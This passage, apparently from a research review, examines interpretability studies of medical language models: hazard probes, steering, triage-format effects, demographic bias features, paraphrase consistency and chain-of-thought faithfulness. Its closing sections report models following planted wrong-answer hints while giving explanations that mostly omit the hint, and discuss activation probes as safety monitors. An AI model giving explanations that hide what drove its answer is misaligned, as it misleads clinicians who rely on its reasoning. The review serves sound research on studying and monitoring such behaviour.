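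That still leaves 39 hazards for which Qwen recommended nothing urgent. Some of these may also be hard to score. Of the physician's 132 hazards, 21 concerned privacy, and a sensible reply to a privacy problem doesn't have to mention a doctor or an emergency room. The gap probably exists, but it is much smaller than 53 points.

### What the probe may have learned

The probe might have scored well by detecting whether a message came from the physician or a patient. Hazards appear in 132 (66%) of the physician's 200 cases but only 12 (6%) of the 200 patient messages. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case hazardous and every patient message harmless would be right on 320 of the 400 cases, with an AUROC of 0.83.

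Basu and colleagues' appendix gives the probe's scores for all 400 cases together, not for each source. But the overall score limits how badly the probe can have done on the physician's cases. At the best layer the AUROC was 0.9816, so the probe ranked about 680 (1.84%) of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazardous and a harmless case in the wrong order. The physician wrote both cases in 8,976 of the possible pairs. Even if every mistake fell among them, the AUROC for the physician's cases alone would be about 0.92, so the probe did much more than recognise the source. For the patient messages, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 0.70. The true figure may be much higher, but it would be based on just 12 hazards.

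The scores at other layers suggest that the probe relied heavily on wording. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, the first of 28, where a model has barely begun to combine one finding with another, and it stayed above 0.95 throughout. The names of symptoms and drugs may be enough to identify most of the hazards, in which case a classifier trained on the words of the messages, without a language model, would do nearly as well. As with the probe that adds up the signs of preeclampsia, this probe might then be detecting the danger itself rather than reading Qwen's judgement of it, and it would be misleading to say that Qwen knew about a danger and failed to act.

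### Four attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the hazards they had missed. They tested one method on Steerling-8B, a model whose developers built it around named concepts, and three on Qwen. For each method, they counted how many missed hazards it corrected and how many correct detections it lost. These are the most favourable settings:

| Method | Model | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
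|---|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to zero | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising autoencoder features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

#### Named concepts

Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model, which means it passes much of its computation through a layer of named concepts, here 33,732. It gives each concept a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies the concept's vector by that weight and adds up the results. Researchers can overwrite any weight while the model runs. For each case, Basu and colleagues used only the other cases to select 20 concepts associated with hazards.

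Oddly, the best result from altering the hazard concepts came from switching them off. A model that relied on these concepts should catch fewer hazards without them. Steerling did lose 25 of its 47 detections, but it also caught 17 hazards it had missed before. Switching off randomly chosen concepts did slightly better overall, correcting 26 misses and losing 29 detections.

In the random control, 55 of the 132 answers changed when a few randomly chosen concepts were set to zero. This should hardly have altered Steerling's computation, because 99.92% of its concept weights were already below 0.01. Its answers probably vary a good deal from one run to the next even without any change to its concepts. A second run of the unaltered model would have shown how many answers change on their own.

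The concepts were also of little use for correcting the model. Their average weight was nearly the same for the hazards Steerling caught (0.053) and those it missed (0.051). Basu and colleagues suggest that the relevant information bypasses the concept layer. Guide Labs, the model's developer, reports better results on a different task. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes suppressing the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, to steer the model away from it. Both reports may be accurate, since keeping a model off a subject may be easier than getting it to detect a drug interaction.

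#### Autoencoder features

No public sparse autoencoder existed for Qwen 2.5 7B, so Basu and colleagues trained one. 3,695 of its 16,384 features were significantly associated with hazards. The researchers set the most strongly associated features at layer 14 to their average level for hazards that Qwen had caught, and then to twice that level, but neither change altered any of its answers.

The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change, which happens in other models. The autoencoder is at least as likely to be at fault. They trained it on a small amount of text. About 1,455 of its features, or 9% of the total, were active on each token, compared with less than 0.001% in Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When so many features are active at once, each one is less likely to stand for a single concept. Nearly a quarter of the features were "hazard" features,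 which also suggests that many of them responded to something broad, such as who had written the message.

A result of exactly zero is suspicious because, in another part of the study, a weak push in a random direction changed 14 of Qwen's 144 answers to hazardous cases. An intervention that changed none of them may have moved the activations too little to test anything. The appendix gives the multipliers for the features but not the size of the resulting push.

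#### Directions from missed to caught hazards

Activation patching usually means copying activations from one run into another, as Marinescu and colleagues did with cases of angina and pneumonia. Basu and colleagues used the term for a form of steering. They took the difference between Qwen's average activations for the hazards it had caught and for those it had missed, scaled it to a length of 1, and added it at layer 22, where the two groups differed most on one of their measures. The truthfulness separator vector is the same difference taken at layer 23. The last two rows of the table therefore describe almost the same experiment at neighbouring layers, so their agreement adds little evidence.

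At a strength of 1, the truthfulness vector corrected 5 misses and lost 5 detections, no better than a random direction, which corrected 7 and lost 7. At a strength of 5, the vector gained a net 10 detections, while a random direction lost a net 6. This is the study's best evidence that the effect depends on which direction is used. At a strength of 10, the vector's net gain rose to 15, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength.

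It is harder to tell what the truthfulness vector represents. It was calculated from the labels "caught" and "missed", but about half of the "missed" replies seem to have recommended action in words the search didn't recognise. The vector may therefore partly represent the difference between "contact the patient's healthcare provider" and "call your doctor", and steering that changed only this phrasing would count as a correction. Basu and colleagues argue that the faulty search affected steered and unsteered answers equally and so did not bias the comparison. That argument is reasonable for a random direction, but less so for a vector calculated partly from the search's mistakes.

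The counts also leave out false alarms. A model that recommended urgent care to everyone would correct every miss and lose no detections, so the same intervention needs testing on the 256 harmless cases. If it also made Qwen send those patients to a doctor, it would have made the model more likely to recommend care in general without improving its ability to tell who was in danger.

Basu and colleagues also used the logit lens to look for words such as "911" and "ambulance" in Qwen's intermediate layers. Even for hazards that Qwen caught, these words ranked 13,380th out of 152,064 on average at the last layer. They conclude that the model represents hazards in a distributed form rather than as particular words. But the lens shows candidates for the next token, and few replies begin with "ambulance", so it could miss that Qwen is about to recommend an ambulance two sentences later.

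### When advice has to fit a letter

Scoring medical advice by making the model choose from a list can change the result, as counting phrases can. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The tool had to choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring the problem at home to D for going to the emergency room now. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

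Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six leading models and varied the wording and the required answer separately. When a model answered in prose, two language models acting as judges converted its advice into a letter. The emergency figures below cover the four cases in which D was the only acceptable answer:

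| Wording of the case | Required answer | Acceptable answers | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient might write | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient might write | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

In the third row, the judges scored half of the emergency answers as C, a visit within 24 to 48 hours, and none lower. The wording of the answers was more urgent than a C suggests. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models told the patient that it looked like ketoacidosis and advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. A clinician who reviewed two of these answers agreed with the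 C and considered them appropriate and safe.

The answer included the danger, but the judges lost that information when they reduced the answer to a letter. A researcher who compared those letters with a probe's output would find a knowledge-action gap that the scoring had created, much as Basu and colleagues' phrase search created one. About 60% of all the prose answers made the level of urgency depend on something the model did not know, and a single-turn test gives the patient no chance to reply.

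Prompt format does not always change scores in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with 17 other scenarios, the same group found that models scored 6.4 points higher with messages like a patient's than with the exam-style prompt. The group concluded that natural conversation rescues triage performance, but withdrew that general claim after the larger test. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues likewise found that a structured prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1 7B's performance by 20.5% and raised Mistral 7B's by 15.4%.

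Each format produces a new answer, so a difference between two rows combines any change in the advice with the change in scoring. The headline figure for ChatGPT Health also depends on very few patients. Of the 33 under-triaged answers behind it, 28 came from two versions of one asthma case, and the clinician did not agree that this patient had to go to the emergency department immediately.

### Looking for the format effect inside three models

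In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated where in a model the effect of the format arises. They gave the 60 cases to two sizes of Gemma 3 and to Qwen3-8B. Each case appeared word for word in two prompts. One ended with the four options and an instruction to choose a letter, and the other let the model answer in prose.

They trained probes to identify the emergency cases from two places in the prompt. One was the description of the patient, and the other was the decision token, the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the start of its answer. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for the letter format and the second for prose:

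| Model | Acceptable answers | AUROC in the description | AUROC at the decision token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% / 71.7% | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% / 71.7% | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% / 68.3% | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

The smallest model did worse when choosing a letter, and the other two did better, although the difference for Qwen was not statistically significant. In all three models, the probe identified emergencies very well in the description and less well at the decision token, where it did no better than guessing in Qwen. The drop in Gemma 3 4B was small enough to be due to chance.

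The formats gave similar results within the patient's description because the answer instructions came after it. A transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the instructions could not affect how the model processed the description. To test whether a model processes the description differently when it has to answer with a letter, the instructions must come first. The researchers used that order in one part of the study, but to predict which answers would change, not to compare how well emergencies could be decoded.

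The near-perfect scores also call for some caution, because the 60 cases are 30 pairs. Both versions in a pair describe the same condition and have the same correct answer, but one includes measurements such as laboratory results and the other gives only symptoms. The researchers tested the probe by leaving out one case at a time, so the other version of that case stayed in the training set. The probe could then score well by matching the two versions of an illness, without detecting urgency in general. Leaving out both versions together would remove that advantage.

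#### What the decision token contains

The loss of information at Qwen's decision token is smaller than it looks. Qwen still gave an acceptable letter for 75% of the cases. That accuracy alone is weak evidence, because many cases allow either C or D and a model that always answered C would score 63%. But Qwen also chose acceptable letters for 5 of the 8 patients who could stay at home, all of whom a constant C would get wrong, so some information about urgency must have reached the answer. The probe may have missed it because it examined only one layer, about 86% of the way through the network, and could find only information in linear form. Later layers can also still bring in information from the patient's story.

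Emergencies were easier to decode at the decision token in Gemma 3 4B than in Gemma 3 12B or Qwen, yet Gemma 3 4B almost never sent anyone to the emergency room. In 1,380 runs with the options in different orders, it chose that advice twice (0.14%), compared with 9.1% of the time for Gemma 3 12B and 7.0% for Qwen. The amount of urgency a probe could find just before the answer evidently did not determine how much urgency the model expressed.

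The researchers also followed three medical features in each model, chosen because they responded more to medical text than to other text. These features were active on the patient's story but inactive at the decision token in all 60 cases. The researchers estimated how much each active feature at that position directly raised or lowered the scores of the four answer letters. In the two Gemma models, features that respond most strongly to the answer instructions accounted for more than 91% of this influence, and the medical features accounted for none. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, also described the model as mainly representing a multiple-choice question at that point.

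These medical features, however, are poor indicators of danger. In Gemma 3 4B they respond to words such as "blood" in "white blood cell count". All three were inactive throughout the symptoms-only version of the asthma emergency, including the description of the patient. Such features are unsurprisingly inactive on the punctuation at the end of a prompt. They were also missing from the 20 most active features at the decision token when the model was about to answer in prose, so their absence cannot explain why the two formats produce different answers.

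#### Shuffled options and small pushes

Shuffling the answer options gives clearer evidence about Gemma 3 4B. In 14 cases the model was wrong when it answered with a letter but right when it answered in prose. In 13 of those, it chose B, an appointment within weeks, when the patient should have seen a doctor within two days. It might have favoured the letter B or the second position, so the researchers tested the other 23 ways of assigning the four pieces of advice to the letters.

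After shuffling, Gemma 3 4B chose the same letter as before only 22.4% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected by chance, but the same advice 64.5% of the time, so it was following the meaning of the options. Its accuracy also rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its 71.7% in prose. The original pairing of letters and advice had somehow caused it to get cases wrong that it could otherwise answer. The other two models kept the same advice even more consistently, and shuffling did not bring their letter scores down to their prose scores, so the pairing does not explain the gap between those scores.

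The researchers also altered Gemma 3 4B's activations. In one intervention, they removed the three features most closely associated with the multiple-choice format. In another, they shifted the activations from their average under that format towards their average in the prose condition. If the multiple-choice state caused the errors, either intervention should have turned some of the wrong Bs into Cs. Depending on the setting, between 0 and 2 of the 60 answers changed. Both answers that changed went from C to B, the opposite of the predicted direction, in cases where either answer was acceptable.

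Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that removing the features changed the activations by about 0.4% of their length on average, and by 11% on the most affected tokens. The strongest push amounted to 6.7%. They consider the removal too small to have changed the model's choice. Neither intervention altered the model's representation of urgency, so the experiments do not test whether that representation affects the answer.

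The researchers favour an output-mapping account, in which a model represents the patient in much the same way in both formats and the difference arises when it converts that representation into a letter or a recommendation. The shuffles support this for Gemma 3 4B, since rearranging the labels improved its answers without changing the patient's description. For the other models, the evidence is mostly that activations near the answer differ between formats, which would happen anyway because only one prompt ends with a list of options. The researchers leave open which mechanisms cause the difference and whether clinical representations they did not measure also vary. They plan to copy activations at the decision token from one format into the other, which would be a more direct test.

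### What a failed correction implies

When a probe finds a danger but steering does not bring it into the answer, the intervention may have been inadequate. This seems true of both the autoencoder experiment, which used an autoencoder of doubtful quality, and the removal of the format features, which changed the activations by less than half a percent on average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had more success with hospital notes after testing many layers and strengths. A failed intervention is more informative when researchers report how much it changed the activations and show that a change of the same size can alter other answers.

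The model may also store the information in several places. Basu and colleagues could identify hazards at every layer of Qwen, so later layers might have restored what they changed at one layer. Researchers could test this by applying Jiang's method of repeated deletion to Qwen and checking whether it then misses many more hazards than it does after random deletions.

The remaining possibility is that the model never used the information the probe found. The probe's high score at layer 0 makes this plausible for Qwen 2.5 7B. The partial success of the truthfulness vector does not count against it, because that vector was derived from the difference between caught and missed hazards and had a cosine of only 0.50 with the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases. The vector may change how Qwen phrases its advice or how readily it raises an alarm, without using any representation of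 the hazard itself.

The weak interventions and unreliable scoring in these studies should be considered before more interesting explanations for the gap between what models represent internally and what they answer. Basu and colleagues suggest that the gap may be a fundamental property of models that generate text one token at a time. Their results are too limited to support that, especially since about half of the misses they tried to correct may not have been misses. The results better support their conclusion that a good probe does not by itself provide a way to fix a model's answers.

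### Using probes to flag cases for review

A probe could still be useful without changing the model's answer. Basu and colleagues propose running one alongside the model as a safety monitor, which would send a case to a clinician when the probe detected a hazard but the model recommended nothing urgent. This could work whether or not the model used the information about the hazard, as long as the probe kept finding it in new patients' cases. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability by its actionability, and a monitor could meet that standard although steering has not.

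The probe would then have to work on a different mix of cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. In 1,000 cases with the study's overall hazard rate of 36%, it would flag 324 hazards and 32 harmless messages, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. At the 6% rate among the real patient messages, it would flag 54 hazards and 47 harmless messages, so only 53% would be correct. A clinic might accept that many false alarms, but it would also need to know that the monitor still caught 90% of hazards in real messages, and twelve examples are too few to establish this.

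A monitor could instead predict when the model is about to make a mistake. At layer 23, the truthfulness vector separated the hazards that Qwen caught from those it missed with an AUROC of 0.814, although the labels came from the faulty phrase search. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B's activations under the letter format to predict which answers would change in prose, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78. Such a warning might be useful because an answer that depends on the format deserves a second look. The team cautions that its medical features are not a validated clinical monitor. Researchers would first have to calibrate them on new cases, check that they are robust, show that they track the risk of under-triage, and test them prospectively on patients.

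A monitor based on activations should also have to beat simpler ones. A clinic could train an ordinary text classifier on the same messages, or have a second language model check each message for hazards. Both would work with models whose activations the clinic cannot see, including most commercial ones. The high AUROC at layer 0 suggests that the text classifier would be hard to beat on Basu and colleagues' cases.

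## Detecting the influence of wording and patient identity

Researchers can also use patching, steering and suppression to look for things that affect a medical answer but shouldn't. If a model predicts that a patient will become violent because he is Black, or detects a collapsed lung only when the doctor phrases the question in a certain way, its reasoning is flawed, regardless of the other steps. Patient identity is harder to judge than wording because sex, age and ancestry sometimes should affect a diagnosis.

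### When a patient's identity should matter

A patient's characteristics should affect a diagnosis only as much as they change the probability of a disease. In an invented example, a disease explains certain symptoms in 20% of patients from one group and 10% from another, so a model should start from those probabilities. If a patient from each group then tests positive on a nearly conclusive test, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the probabilities rise to 99.6% and 99.1%, and the group should hardly matter. A model that still treated the two patients very differently would give group membership too much weight. Some characteristics should not affect certain decisions at all. For example, two patients in equal pain from the same injury should get the same pain relief, whatever their race.

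Language models can exaggerate real differences between groups. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, had OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, write 1,000 short descriptions of patients with each of several diseases. They also give the real US figures:

| Disease | Group | Share of real patients | Share of OLMo's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
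| Multiple sclerosis | Women | 76% | 94% |
| Sarcoidosis | Women | 64% | 98% |
| Sarcoidosis | Black patients | 37.6% | 69% |
| Hepatitis B | Asian patients | 21.1% | 74% |

If the same exaggeration carried over into diagnosis, OLMo would treat being Black as about 3.7 times stronger evidence for sarcoidosis than it is. But it may not carry over. For example, a textbook author might always choose a woman as the typical patient with multiple sclerosis and still diagnose men correctly.

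Researchers cannot tell from activations alone whether a model is using a patient characteristic properly. A feature for the patient's race could be just as active whether the use is proper or not, and it could be active without having much effect. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) asked three open models to guess patients' race from sentences in clinical notes that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Neurons connected with Asian countries and languages were consistently active, while those connected with explicit words such as "Asian" had negative average activation. Yet altering the first group changed the answers less than altering the second. To judge whether an influence is improper, researchers therefore have to measure its effect on the answer and compare that with the effect it should have had.

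### Finding gender and race inside a model

Ahsan and colleagues located these characteristics in OLMo by activation patching. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and recorded the MLP output at the word "Male". They then copied it into a request for a patient with a disease that OLMo associates with women, at the last token of the disease's name. To compare layers, they measured the rise in the probability of "Male" as a share of the largest possible rise:

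(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Copying at layer 18 had the largest effect. At its original strength, the copied output did not change the gender of the patients OLMo described, but at double strength it made all of them male, and the text remained fluent.

The name of a disease can also carry information about the patient's sex. When the researchers copied the MLP output for "preeclampsia" into a request for a patient with colon cancer, without amplifying it, the share of women rose from 8% to 96%. If Claude's preeclampsia features overlap with its representation of the patient's sex in the same way, suppressing them in the experiment on Claude could also have altered that representation, which might have contributed to the change in the answer.

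The model's encoding of race was spread across more layers than its encoding of gender. Patching had an effect at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer changed the patient's race less reliably than it had changed gender. Patching up to 11 neighbouring layers at once worked better.

The researchers then tested whether these representations affect clinical judgements. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and assigned each patient a gender or race by patching. The share of patients OLMo predicted to be at risk of depression was 3.5 percentage points higher when it represented them as female rather than male, and 8.25 points higher when it represented them as Black rather than white. When the gender or race was stated in words instead, the differences were 3.6 and 4.3 points. Both methods changed the predictions in the same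 direction, but patching at double strength may have exaggerated the effect of race.

It is hard to say how much of either difference is improper. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so there is some reason for a model to estimate a higher risk for them. But diagnosis rates also depend on whom doctors examine and believe, and the researchers did not specify how large a legitimate difference would be.

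They also had OLMo produce ranked differential diagnoses. Changing the patient's gender moved the correct diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places, and changing race moved it by 0.08. Both differences were statistically significant, but the researchers used only one case for gender and one for race, sampling 500 lists from each, so the results may not apply to other patients. Shifts this small would seldom matter to a doctor reading the list.

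### Strengthening and removing a race feature

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used GemmaScope autoencoders to look for representations of race in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They trained a probe on the autoencoder features to predict whether a discharge summary described a Black or a white patient, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In each model, the most predictive feature responds to phrases such as "African American". This feature alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

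The same feature is active on mentions of cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds, as well as some conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. The researchers found these associations by reading the notes on which the feature was most active, so they didn't have to guess them in advance. The public labels for features come from general text and would have been of little help with hospital notes. For example, one feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs responded to replacement heart valves.

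To test whether the race feature affects answers, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it while the models answered whether the patient in each of 500 hospital summaries was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

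This probably reflects a racial stereotype, but the feature is also active on gunshot wounds and fights with the police. Strengthening it may therefore have made the models represent violence directly, as well as represent the patient as Black. Repeating the experiment with the patient's race stated in words would help to separate these explanations.

#### Where removal failed

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by setting the race feature to zero. This worked fairly well when they asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition. The figures are the share of invented patients who were Black:

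| Condition | Model | Unaltered | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Race feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

It hardly worked on more realistic tasks. The researchers wrote either "African-American" or the white equivalent into otherwise identical cases, and measured how much this changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no". The clearest test was on pain relief, because every patient in it should have received medication. The larger model's score for "yes" was 0.20 lower for Black patients, which would reduce a 50% chance of treatment to about 45%. The smaller model's score was 0.17 higher for Black patients.

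The largest gap, 0.51, was in the larger model's assessment of whether a patient was at risk of fibroids. A gap of that size would raise a 50% probability to about 62%. Fibroids are more common in Black women, so some of the gap could be legitimate. Ahsan and Wallace count it as bias because they had asked the model to look for evidence in the patient's own history.

They then zeroed every feature they could connect with race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. This left the racial gap unchanged in three of the five tests and reduced it by 0.05 or less in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of the tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to suspect white patients of abuse.

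Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases a model's representation of race is more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts. If its representation of gestational hypertension also carries information about race, removing that information could damage its medical knowledge. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) similarly found that the bias caused by users' incorrect hints is highly distributed in MedGemma-27B.

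### When rewording changes the answer

A patient's sex or ancestry can be relevant to a diagnosis, but the wording of a question should never affect it if the meaning stays the same. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this with 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and another language model kept those it judged to have the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray. On X-rays from a Boston hospital, between 3% and 37% of the rewordings reversed the yes-or-no answer, depending on the model. The figure for MedGemma 4B was 6.7%.

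To look for a cause, the researchers collected 158 pairs of questions to which MedGemma 4B gave opposite answers. Feature 3818 at layer 17, halfway through the network, often changed sharply between the two wordings. For "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), the feature's activation was 0 and the model clearly favoured "yes". For "Is pleural fluid present?", the activation was 268 and the model slightly favoured "no".

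They then ran each reworded question again, subtracting only the change in the feature's activation, f, along its decoder direction, w:

h′ = h_reworded − (f_reworded − f_original) w

On average, this undid 44.8% of the shift between "yes" and "no", and it restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 pairs. The feature therefore accounts for part of the shift, and for much more of it in some pairs than in others.

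Setting the feature to zero for every question reduced the share of questions with at least one contradictory answer from 15.6% to 10.8%, while MedGemma's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Doing the same to a control feature with a similar average activation had almost no effect, leaving the share at 15.4%. This is good evidence that the gain in consistency depends on which feature the researchers remove.

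The size of the improvement is less certain. This test used 4,407 questions from the Boston collection, but the filtered benchmark has only 3,266, so the test apparently included rewordings that the filter later rejected. The filter removed 93.3% of rewordings that involved negation, and setting the feature to zero helped most with a closely related type of rewording. Some of the contradictions this prevented may therefore have been reasonable answers to questions with different meanings.

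Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried rewriting every question into one standard form, which reduced contradictions to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. In principle, this should remove nearly all contradictions, since the model gives the same answer to identical questions about the same X-ray. The rewriting must have failed to standardize many of the questions, and a better version might make altering the activations unnecessary.

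#### An influential feature without a clear name

It is still unclear what feature 3818 represents. *PSF-Med* concludes that it responds to formal clinical language and reports an activation of at most 50 for the casual question "Does this show X?". Its companion paper, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), reports an activation of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and concludes that the feature distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. Neither description explains the pleural effusion example, where both questions ask whether fluid is present and neither is casual.

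Locating the feature did not show where best to correct the model either. In the companion paper, the researchers fine-tuned different groups of layers to make the answers more consistent. Training layers 15 to 19, around the feature, reduced the average shift between "yes" and "no" by 80%, while training layers 0 to 10 reduced it by 86%.

### Finding one fault and ruling out the rest

An improper influence is easier to verify than sound reasoning. Researchers only have to show that a model gives different answers to two versions of a case that should get the same answer. They don't have to define clinical reasoning or trace the whole computation, and they often don't need the model's activations. Ahsan and Wallace found a racial gap in all five of their realistic tests just by changing the patient's stated race. Interpretability is more useful for discovering influences that nobody thought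 to test, such as the association between race and imprisonment, and for identifying which representations carry them.

Ruling out an influence is much harder than detecting one. Changes to the text showed that race affected the models' answers, yet setting the race features to zero barely changed the answers in the realistic tests. The features evidently captured little of how race affected the answers, and a researcher with only that result might have concluded that race had no effect.

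To show that a whole answer was soundly reasoned, researchers would have to rule out every improper influence and show that the model gave the medical evidence its proper weight. Consistent answers don't establish this. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma 27B gave contradictory answers about half as often as MedGemma 4B, but 85% of its answers stayed the same when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, compared with 66% for the smaller model. Some of those unchanged answers may have been correct, since an unchanged "no" is right for a healthy patient. The companion paper describes a more extreme case. When the researchers trained MedGemma 4B only to give consistent answers, it learned to answer "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed.

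## Explanations in words: written reasoning and translated activations

Most doctors will never see a model's activations, so if they want to know how it reached a diagnosis, they will read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before or with its answer. This explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A doctor can judge from the text whether the medicine is sound, but not whether the explanation is faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the prompt or the reasoning and observing how the answer responds. They have also begun to translate activations into English, which gives them a second account to compare with the model's own.

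### The case for reading the model's reasoning

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) argued in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* that a model that imitates a doctor's reasoning gives doctors a way to check its answers. They gave GPT-4 about 500 exam questions without the answer options and prompted it to reason in different styles. It was right 78% of the time when it wrote a differential diagnosis, 72% when it wrote out Bayesian probabilities, and 76% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. None of these differences was statistically significant.

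They then examined 100 of GPT-4's rationales and found false logic in 65% of those for wrong answers and 18% of those for correct ones. A doctor can use this difference to judge an answer. If the model is right 78% of the time, a rationale without false logic raises the chance that the answer is right to about 89%, and a rationale with it lowers the chance to about 50%. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists more than a list of differential diagnoses did, apparently because they could better judge whether the model was correct.

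Neither result requires the reasoning to be faithful, because a false statement about a patient is a warning sign even if it played no part in producing the answer. Savage and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have explained its diagnoses after the fact in whatever style the prompt requested. The style is easy to copy without doing the calculation. One Bayesian rationale they wrote for the model to imitate raises the probability of Dressler syndrome, an inflammation that can follow a heart attack, from 0.01% to 5% and then 10%. It then gives 55% as the probability of "myocardial infarction" but concludes that the patient has Dressler syndrome.

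*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on real cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of specialists wrote reference diagnoses and reasoning for 300 of the cases, and a jury of three language models scored the ten models against these references. The scores for diagnosis and clinical reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.85.

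Good diagnoses came with good reasoning, but this correlation does not show that the models were doing more than matching patterns. A model that recognised a disease from a few key words and then composed a textbook justification would produce the same correlation, because its justification would resemble the specialists' reasoning only when it had picked the right disease. The scoring probably raised the correlation too, since the same jury scored both qualities and an argument for the wrong disease can hardly match a reference argument for the right one.

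### Planting a hint

A better test uses cases in which researchers know that something other than the medical evidence changed the answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, put 100 medical exam questions to three leading models of 2025, and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint pointed to a wrong option, the models usually followed it:

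| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

Following the hint can be reasonable, since a user who says which answer is correct may well be right. The bigger problem is that a doctor reading an explanation from ChatGPT or Gemini would find a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign that the answer came from the prompt. Afolabi and colleagues used fixed text patterns to search for mentions of the hint, so they may have missed subtle ones, although their manual spot checks agreed with the search.

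The rates also depend on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tests six kinds of hint, notes that more explicit wording may make models more likely both to follow a hint and to mention it. Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B. The models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time, so they had almost no influence to report in their explanations.

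### Removing the evidence or the reasoning

Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer only about 10% of the time, which they take as a sign that many of the cited steps had not produced the original answer.

However, a sound diagnosis often stays the same when one finding is removed. One question describes a baby with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells. A doctor who used all of this to diagnose Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder, would probably make the same diagnosis without the silver hair. A low rate of changed answers is therefore weak evidence of unfaithfulness. Removing several findings at once, or the one finding that separates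 two diseases, would be a stronger test.

The researchers also report that removing the models' evidence corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. Accuracy still fell slightly in all three models. The difference between the two rates was statistically significant only for ChatGPT, whose correction rate is based on the eight questions it originally got wrong.

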